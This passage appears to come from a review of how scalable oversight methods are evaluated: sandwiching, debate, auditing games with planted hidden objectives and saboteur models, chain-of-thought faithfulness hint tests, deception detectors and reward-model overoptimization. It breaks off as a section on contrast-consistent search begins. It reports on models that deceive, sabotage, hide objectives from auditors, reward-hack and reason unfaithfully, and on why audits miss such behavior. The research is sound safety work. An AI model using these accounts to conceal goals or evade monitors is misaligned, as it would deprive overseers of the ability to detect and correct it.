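Weak-to-strong experiments leave the supervisor's mistakes in place and test whether a stronger model can learn to avoid them. Most scalable oversight proposals instead try to prevent the mistakes by giving the supervisor help from AI models that may themselves be wrong or dishonest. To test this help, researchers need a supervisor who cannot judge the answers alone and someone else who can.

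### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an oversight experiment called sandwiching. As Bowman, Hyun and colleagues explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), researchers pick a task at which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with many outdated and false claims. People without medical training would have to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

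The full experiment has three steps:

1. Non-experts prompt, question or train the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably.
2. Experts examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
3. The researchers revise the oversight method and repeat both steps.

The experts provide the ground truth, and they take part only at the end of each round. The aim is to find a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, so that the experts are no longer needed.

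Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. An answer key replaced the experts, and the participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. Some answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which require specialist knowledge. Others answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which they could consult for five minutes.

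| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points or more above either alone. By the same calculation as PGR, the model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. But the expert score for MMLU, 90%, is only a guess by the benchmark's creators at what a committee of experts would score.

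Bowman and colleagues also used the answer key to select participants and give them feedback. Each task had five participants, and the researchers left out one from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without any help. The design requires people who need help, and the researchers could identify them only by using the key. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They acknowledge that this removes a central difficulty of oversight, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

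The revealed answers seem to have taught the participants little, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But this comparison would miss anything that people learn quickly, and a later experiment shows that they can learn quickly whether to trust an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. In the first four conversations, it always defended the correct answer with some students and always defended the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against every student's original answer.

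When students had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the perfect record persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, and the model that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without that feedback, the models persuaded 90% and 89%. Another experiment randomly chose which students got feedback and had the model argue against a correct answer that they were very sure of. With feedback, the reliable model persuaded 67% and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, they persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

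So four corrected answers were enough to change how much people trusted the model, and Bowman and colleagues' participants had seen fifty by the halfway point. Some of the benefit these participants got from their assistant may have depended on this feedback, which supervisors of superhuman AI would not have.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 with two equally capable models and a less capable judge in mind. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly, making honesty the best strategy.

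*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by hiding the QuALITY stories from the judge. The debaters could read and quote the story, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, while the judge asks questions.

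| | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge who can read the story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues took unusual care to keep the answer key out of their method. They tuned the debaters to persuade the judge more often, and chose the human judges by their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, not by their accuracy. But they used the key to help choose the questions, keeping only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Their results therefore provide little evidence about debates over disputed answers.

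Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks. In the reading tasks, the judge could not see the article. In the others, which included mathematics, science and logic, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is a weak baseline because in half of consultancies the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the reading tasks but brought little or no advantage on the others. Judges who could read the article did better than those who relied on debate.

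### Does a missing text resemble a missing ability?

Some of the gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment must come from debaters passing on parts of the story that the judge cannot see. The judge could answer the question after reading the story, so one genuine quotation may be enough to settle it. Debaters cannot help in this way when a judge has a whole proof but cannot follow it, because no passage is missing. Khan and colleagues also note that their results depend on verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which it was right.

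Kenton and colleagues got weak results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, which suggests that these tasks differ a good deal from ones where the judge lacks information. Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at judges who can see everything.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The answer key consists of test programs and hidden solutions. The score is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

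Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In one of the three, a simpler prompt halved the gain. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. A supervisor could read the judge's reasoning to see whether it checks objections, but would need an answer key to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. The researchers also say that five pairings are too few to establish the rule.

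*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

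This is better evidence for debate than another experiment with a hidden text would be, but the effect is smaller than the sixteen-point gain suggests. The judges started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have gained them almost nine of those points on average.

The same debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Researchers often use weak models as cheap stand-ins for human judges, and these results suggest that doing so can change an experiment's conclusion.

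Neither study tests answers whose flaws the judge could not recognize even after someone pointed them out. Carro and colleagues' participants lacked facts more than reasoning ability. Elasky and colleagues' judges lacked skill, but a critic could give them something concrete to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. We can learn from experiments with hidden texts whether debate can bring out checkable evidence, but we learn much less about answers for which a weak judge can check nothing.

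### Agent score difference

Judge accuracy has another weakness as a measure of oversight: it can be high when there is no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a rule called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose the correct answer, so the judge's accuracy is high.

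Kenton and colleagues let a consultant choose which answer to defend, and judges were equally convinced whether it chose correctly or not. When a debater chose instead and faced an opponent, judges did slightly worse than with the consultant if the choice was right, but much better if it was wrong.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. They run the same procedure twice, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. The *agent score difference* is

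ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the model defend it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the model defend that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 (with natural logarithms), and honesty pays a little. Under OpenTrust, both are 1 and the difference is zero.

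The researchers tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Stronger models argued for the answers, some of them with a calculator that the judge did not have. They used a variant of the score that runs from −2 to 2:

| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

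Debate looks far better than consultancy but only slightly better than having the judge answer without help. Judges did much worse with consultancy than when they read a single argument and couldn't ask questions, so the conversation seems to have made them easier to mislead.

The metric needs labels because the researchers must know which answer is true before they can assign the two roles. Without labels, they could still have a model defend each answer in turn, and might find that the judge gives one 0.8 and the other 0.6. They would then know which answer scores higher, but not whether it is true. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the metric also assumes that a model instructed to argue for a falsehood behaves much like one that chooses to deceive.

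### Finding the actual error

A judge can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason and still be scored as correct. If that happens often, a method that works on today's questions may fail on harder ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects long solutions to difficult questions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with expert notes on where the errors are or what they are. The model under test decides whether a solution is flawed and describes any error it finds, and another model compares that description with the expert's.

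GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, but worse at naming the errors in them. In the hardest set, arguments about computer programs reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, so all of them would count as successes under judge accuracy. The best model identified the actual fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%.

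Richer labels are also harder to get right. A single clinician named the recorded error in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, while the best model named it in 80%. The clinician may have missed errors, or may have described a real problem differently from the colleagues who wrote the key. Either way, a model that outperforms individual experts by this much is nearly too capable for their annotations to serve as an oracle.

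Some researchers hope to postpone that point by having people judge criticism instead of answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea that criticizing a critique is easier than criticizing the original answer, and that this continues at higher levels. At the first level, a person reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives a verdict. At the second, a person also reads two such critiques, and at the third, two critiques of those critiques. Exam keys supplied the correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of the people at each level, with the larger of two Qwen models as the AI:

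| Whose work people judged | Answering directly | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Other people's, English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| The AI's, harder mathematics | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| The AI's, harder English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Higher levels of critique also take more work, because each builds on all the levels below it. A fair baseline for the second level is therefore a majority vote over several first-level critiques that take the same total effort. Across five kinds of exam question, the second level beat this vote by zero to four percentage points, but each exam had only 64 questions, so a single question is worth 1.6 points. This is weak evidence for adding a second level, though the first is clearly useful.

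When people judged AI work, accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of four experiments. The researchers had also removed questions that the AI always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, because uniform answers give critics nothing to compare. Removing the always-wrong questions excluded the cases in which a supervisor would most need to notice a mistake. AI critics did badly in such cases. Given two wrong answers, one Qwen model found the right answer about 1% of the time.

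### What a supervisor can see without the key

Every accuracy figure so far depends on an answer key. Without one, a supervisor can still observe how often a model persuades judges, how often judges change their minds, and how confident they are.

Khan and colleagues proposed the first of these, the win rate, as something to optimize when there are no labels. In debate, this worked. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, because they improved more at defending correct answers than at defending incorrect ones. In consultancy, the more persuasive the model, the *less* accurate the judge. Suppose the judge believes the consultant in a share *c* of the cases where it defends the correct answer and a share *w* of those where it defends the wrong one. Each happens half the time, so

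win rate = (c + w) / 2 and accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2.

If a consultant is assigned the correct and wrong answers equally often, and wins 90% of the time with the correct answer and 40% with the wrong one, its overall win rate is 65% and the judge is right 75% of the time. If optimization raises those two rates to 95% and 65%, the overall win rate rises to 80% but the judge's accuracy falls to 65%. If the consultant always wins, the judge is right 50% of the time. Someone who saw only the win rates would have reported progress in both procedures.

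Changes of mind are no more informative by themselves. On questions with two options, the number of changes, like the number of disagreements between student and supervisor, limits how far accuracy can have moved but does not show whether it rose or fell. Carro and colleagues found that changes can follow the majority instead of the truth. In their experiment, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 watched a debate and then discussed it. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges primed with the true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while those primed with the false belief adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed.

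Confidence is the most promising of the three signals. The scales differ between studies, so the figures below are only roughly comparable:

| Who judged | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People reading debates about a hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | at least 75% | 94% |
| People reading debates with nothing hidden (Carro and colleagues) | at least 75% | 74% |
| Participants with an assistant, combined vote on MMLU (Bowman and colleagues) | 99% | 81% |
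| Students after a model argued against their answer (Jones and colleagues) | 76% on average | 47% |

In both debate studies, the more confident judgments were more often right, so a supervisor could have improved accuracy by discarding the less confident ones. But at the same confidence threshold, 6% of the remaining judgments were wrong in one study and 26% in the other, and the supervisor could not have known these error rates without the answer key. Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy for the students, possibly because they had heard only one side. Their average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76% during the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

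This matters most when developers train a model on the judge's approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval raised approval without raising correctness. The students' behavior helps explain how. When they were very sure of an answer and had no experience with the model, false arguments persuaded them less often than true ones (57% against 84%). On the questions they were least sure of, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones. People who can't rely on their own knowledge will tend to approve of correct and incorrect answers alike if the argument is good enough.

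An opposing debater might supply the knowledge that the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training models through debate reduces reward hacking, compared with standard training on feedback from an AI judge. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. A rising win rate alone would not show whether debaters had improved at the task or at exploiting the judge.

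## Experiments in which researchers plant the truth to be found

An expert's answer key becomes less useful as models catch up with the experts. Researchers can get around this by creating the answer themselves. They train a bad habit into a model, slip a hint into a question or tell a model to lie, and then test whether a method detects it. They know what they planted even if the model is more capable than they are. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a common reason for working this way: when misalignment arises by itself, researchers often don't know the ground truth and struggle to control for other causes.

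The basic score is the share *r* of planted items that the method finds. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If audits never raise false alarms, then

P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p),

where *p* is the chance before the audit. An audit that finds 87% of hidden objectives brings the chance down from 10% to 1.4%, while one that finds 22% only brings it down to 8%. Both rates occur in a single benchmark described below, for traits that researchers planted in different ways. The company needs the rate for objectives that nobody planted, which these experiments can't measure.

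### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game in 2025. Their model exploited systematic biases in reward models and concealed that it did so, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a replication of it. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors could only exchange text with the models, which was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

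People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. The benchmark has 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one in two ways, by training a Llama model on conversations that demonstrate the behavior or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which makes 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and writes ten guesses, and another model checks whether any is right.

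With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It has a helper model write many openings of texts, which the audited model continues outside the usual chat format. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior:

| How the model learned the behavior, and not to confess | Average success across tools |
|---|---|
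| Documents, then imitation of answers that reveal nothing | 51.3% |
| Conversations, then training that also penalizes confessions | 22.2% |

The text-completion tool reached 86.6% on the first group. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points on the second group, and nine of the twelve did worse.

An auditor with ten guesses gets credit if one matches the answer key, but a company without a key would not know which of the ten to believe. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would flag a harmless model. The researchers also used 12 of the models to develop their tools. One of the paper's showcase results comes from one of those 12 models, in which a tool raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8.

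A success shows that an auditor with this tool can find this behavior when it has been planted this way. If the auditor misses the behavior, then auditor and tool together can't rule it out, though the fault may lie with the auditor rather than the tool. In one case, summaries of test conversations clearly described a model growing more and more enthusiastic, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy. A wrong guess is harder to interpret because the model may have problems that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that the original Llama model already had, so an auditor could find a real problem and still fail the test.

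In a smaller game at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. A human auditor read the results of the company's automated tests and classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but lost it when summarizing thousands of conversations.

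Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but an audit that misses half of all saboteurs would still do so one time in eight. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide. On the other hand, the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

### Hints that a model may or may not mention

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Supervisors can read it for signs of trouble, but this helps only if the text reflects what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it sometimes doesn't. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes their finding that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalize that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on newer models in *Reasoning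 Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

A typical test goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is the share of these changed answers in which the model's reasoning mentions using the hint. If 200 of 1,000 answers change to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions using the hint in 60 of them, the score is 30%. However, models also change their answers by chance from one run to the next. If 30 of the 200 would have changed anyway, the hint caused only 170 changes, and the true rate could be as high as 35%.

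Researchers could run this test on questions that nobody can answer, because they need to know which answer the hint suggested, not which one is correct. They still need a reader who can recognize when the model admits to using the hint.

An admission shows that the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence in this case. If the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the researchers have found a real omission. The test misses hints that only raise the model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway, because the answer doesn't change. It also can't detect influences that nobody thought to plant.

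Some of the newer results are reassuring. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, though the comparison used only hints that tempted the model to agree with the user. It also describes work on *monitorability* that found a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors from its reasoning. The result can also depend on where researchers look for the admission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that what open-weight models acknowledge in their reasoning differs from what they acknowledge in their answers.

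*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues differently for each. As in the test with planted hints, reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. The similar results don't show that a model which mentions 80% of the planted hints it uses also mentions 80% of its ordinary biases.

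### Lies told on instruction

Researchers can easily plant a hint by writing it into the prompt. Deception is harder to plant because it depends on what the model believes and intends, which they can't write in directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A detector for it might be a probe that classifies activations as honest or deceptive. Researchers need reliably labelled examples to test the probe, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them.

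Researchers usually instruct a model to lie, or put it in a situation that encourages lying, and label the result as deceptive. But the model may only be carrying out a reflex. A model that learned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like an opossum playing dead, which misleads a predator without planning to, than a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

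The model may also be role-playing. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before telling the lie. When the researchers asked Gemini who would likely write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher. It is doubtful that a model in this position is trying to deceive anyone.

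A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. They suspect that Gemini believed it, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie.

These ambiguities can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose that of 100 transcripts labeled deceptive, 30 contain strategic deception and 70 contain role-play. A detector that catches all the strategic deception and none of the role-play scores 30%, while one that catches only the role-play scores 70% despite being useless for finding strategic deception. In an auditing game, researchers know that a miss means the auditor overlooked something. Here, a miss may mean that the transcript contained no deceptive intent. Likewise, an apparent false alarm may be correct if the examples labeled honest contain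 deception that nobody noticed.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways out:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could rely on a written chain of thought that states an intention to deceive. This gives fairly clear labels for current models. But it labels all unspoken deception as honest, so a detector that caught some would lose points for it.
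- They could train a false belief into the model. Then they would have to check that the model really holds it, which is the original problem again, and if they also train the model to hide the belief, the check becomes harder. One promising compromise is a belief that shows in behavior. For instance, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is of a particular gender, which changes their answers even though they won't reveal the belief.
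- They could study deception that occurs without prompting. Here the researchers have less control, and more explanations compete.

We can usually work out what an animal believes from its actions because we can guess its motive, such as food. This is harder with a language model because we are unsure of its motives as well as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation the only actions we can observe are more statements.

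Smith and colleagues object that researchers currently have no way to test whether detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. A developer would want such a test before halting a deployment because a detector went off. Smith and colleagues do not claim that the detectors will fail, and these detectors may generalize well, as many methods in machine learning have.

### Gold reward models

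Researchers can also plant the standard by which answers are judged. Developers optimize language models to score well on a reward model, which is only a proxy for human preference, so too much optimization makes the answers worse. Measuring when this happens would require new human judgments at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the *gold* model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments of 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller models while tracking its score on the gold model.

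They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With *d* as its square root, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when they used best-of-n sampling, which means drawing *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy likes best. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d). Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline.

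For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a divergence of 6.25. Since the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching it takes about 1,400 answers per question. Drawing more would select answers that score higher on the proxy but lower on the gold model.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it by predicting the results for up to 60,000. They also ruled out one simple explanation of the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the proxy's score would be illusory. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, half of it would be. But the rest would be real, so the gold score would keep rising. Either the noise has a different distribution, then, or the proxy fails in some more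 systematic way.

Without the gold model, a developer would see the proxy's score keep rising and could not fit α or β. The experiment shows that overoptimization happens and what form it takes when one model imitates another. If the gold score did not decline for a given proxy, that would show only that the proxy was robust over the range tested. The experiment also misses errors in the gold model itself. If the gold model wrongly prefers confident answers, the proxies learn this preference as if it were correct, and the gold score rises when the language model exploits it. All of Gao and colleagues' reward models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, which may have made the gold model easier to imitate than human judgment.

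*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let K be the divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average improvement is then at most

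σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within divergence K can't favor good answers by more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, so the data can't support a gain larger than the expected best of 2pM draws. This second limit grows slowly with more data, rising only 38% when pM goes from a thousand to a million.

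Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from a different model family. The pattern explained 97 to 99% of the variation. They recommend allowing a divergence of about log(*pM*), since more would risk overoptimization. A developer could almost use this as a stopping rule without a gold model, because *M*, the number of comparisons in the data, is known. But *p* is a simplification whose value nobody can look up, and the evidence for the rule again comes from gold scores.

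### Are planted traits easier to find?

The main objection to these experiments is that planting leaves traces. Researchers usually create a hidden trait by training a finished model on a small, uniform dataset. A trait that arises by accident would come from a long and varied training process and might be more diffuse. If so, a tool could do well in auditing games by detecting traces of the planting.

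*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence that training a model on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations. It compares the activations of 33 models before and after such training, using only the first few words of random web pages. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that couldn't see them managed 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which is much broader, left few traces or none.

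A model's output can also reveal that its behavior was planted. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined AuditBench models whose training documents described a fictional AI called PRISM-4. About 15% of 18,584 completions from smaller versions of these models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, and in a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt. In a comment on the post, a group of independent researchers reported that a tool designed to find such leaks detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviors on average, more than any other tool. They don't find this reassuring, because they expect future deceptive models not to leak in this way. Responding to a separate Arcadia finding about damaged reasoning, an AuditBench author said that the benchmark's core results came from the larger Llama models.

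*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of ways to plant a trait in a model. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched most versions of a quirk on how often the model displayed it. They then applied several tools that read a model's activations, including an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using the activation oracle identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. The average was 11% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training, which is probably closer to how an accidental quirk would arise, and 16% when a clean model learned the quirk from the outputs of another model that had it.

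These results support the objection, but planting doesn't always make detection easier. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models whose general abilities had suffered from the planting. One set had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for reasons got none. Across 19 of the Lottery models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge also revealed more about their quirk under the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into likely words (the correlation was 0.76). Damage from planting can therefore make a trait harder to find with one tool, even when traces of the training make it detectable with another.

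Researchers have also not settled how to plant more realistic traits. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with the activation oracle in eight comparisons. Detection fell substantially in two, rose in two and barely changed in four.

Some researchers reply that a planted trait doesn't have to be realistic if it is harder to find than the real thing. *Three types of model organism* calls such cases worst-case models, and counts AuditBench among them. An auditor who can find traits that are hard to discover should also be able to find easier ones. The argument is valid, but it needs independent evidence that the planted case is harder. A commenter on the post objects that this is only a hope, and adds that planted models can show that a failure exists but can't prove that there are none.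 The results on leaked training text suggest that at least some of AuditBench's models are easier to audit than their resistance to confession implies.

A more modest reply is to use many kinds of planted models. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that diversity could make up for much of the lack of realism. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise recommend testing tools on models made with many training methods, since nobody knows which will most resemble future models. If a tool works on all of them, it probably doesn't depend on the traces left by any one method, though it could still depend on something common to all planting.

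Tests on traits that arose on their own would answer the objection more directly, and a few exist. The auditing agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It also found behaviors in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody knows how many unplanted behaviors Claude 4 had, so the fraction the agent found is unknown.

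Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both kinds of trait. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small random fraction of its parameters change. A model that already has the behavior should pick it up more easily. The score is

recovered elicitability = (strength of the behavior after limited training) / (strength after full training).

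Researchers tested five pairs of small models, each with one model that had a planted behavior and one that did not. Ten standard attacks did not distinguish the two models in a pair, but limited training did. Limited training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. The researchers had selected these seven because they showed their planted behavior clearly.

The unplanted test used a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search for prompts had discovered this behavior. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, so those two behaviors served as controls. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both controls. The method also detected a Gemma model's tendency to express distress in long conversations,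 a tendency two other models lacked.

This is the best evidence so far that success on planted traits can carry over to unplanted ones. However, the auditor must already suspect the behavior, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The results may also be too optimistic about traits that every existing method has missed, because researchers knew about the false claims and the distress only after somebody had found them by other means. Choosing different examples would not remove this selection effect, since any unplanted trait that can serve as a test is one that some existing method can detect.

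## Methods that use no labels but are tested with them

Even the best tests for hidden traits need an auditor who already suspects something. Some researchers instead try to get the answers from the model itself. A language model has probably learned a good deal about which statements are true, because this helps it predict text. *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a model to report this knowledge without giving it labeled examples. These methods suit superhuman AI because they don't need a supervisor who knows the answers, but researchers have needed labels to find out whether the methods work.

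### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

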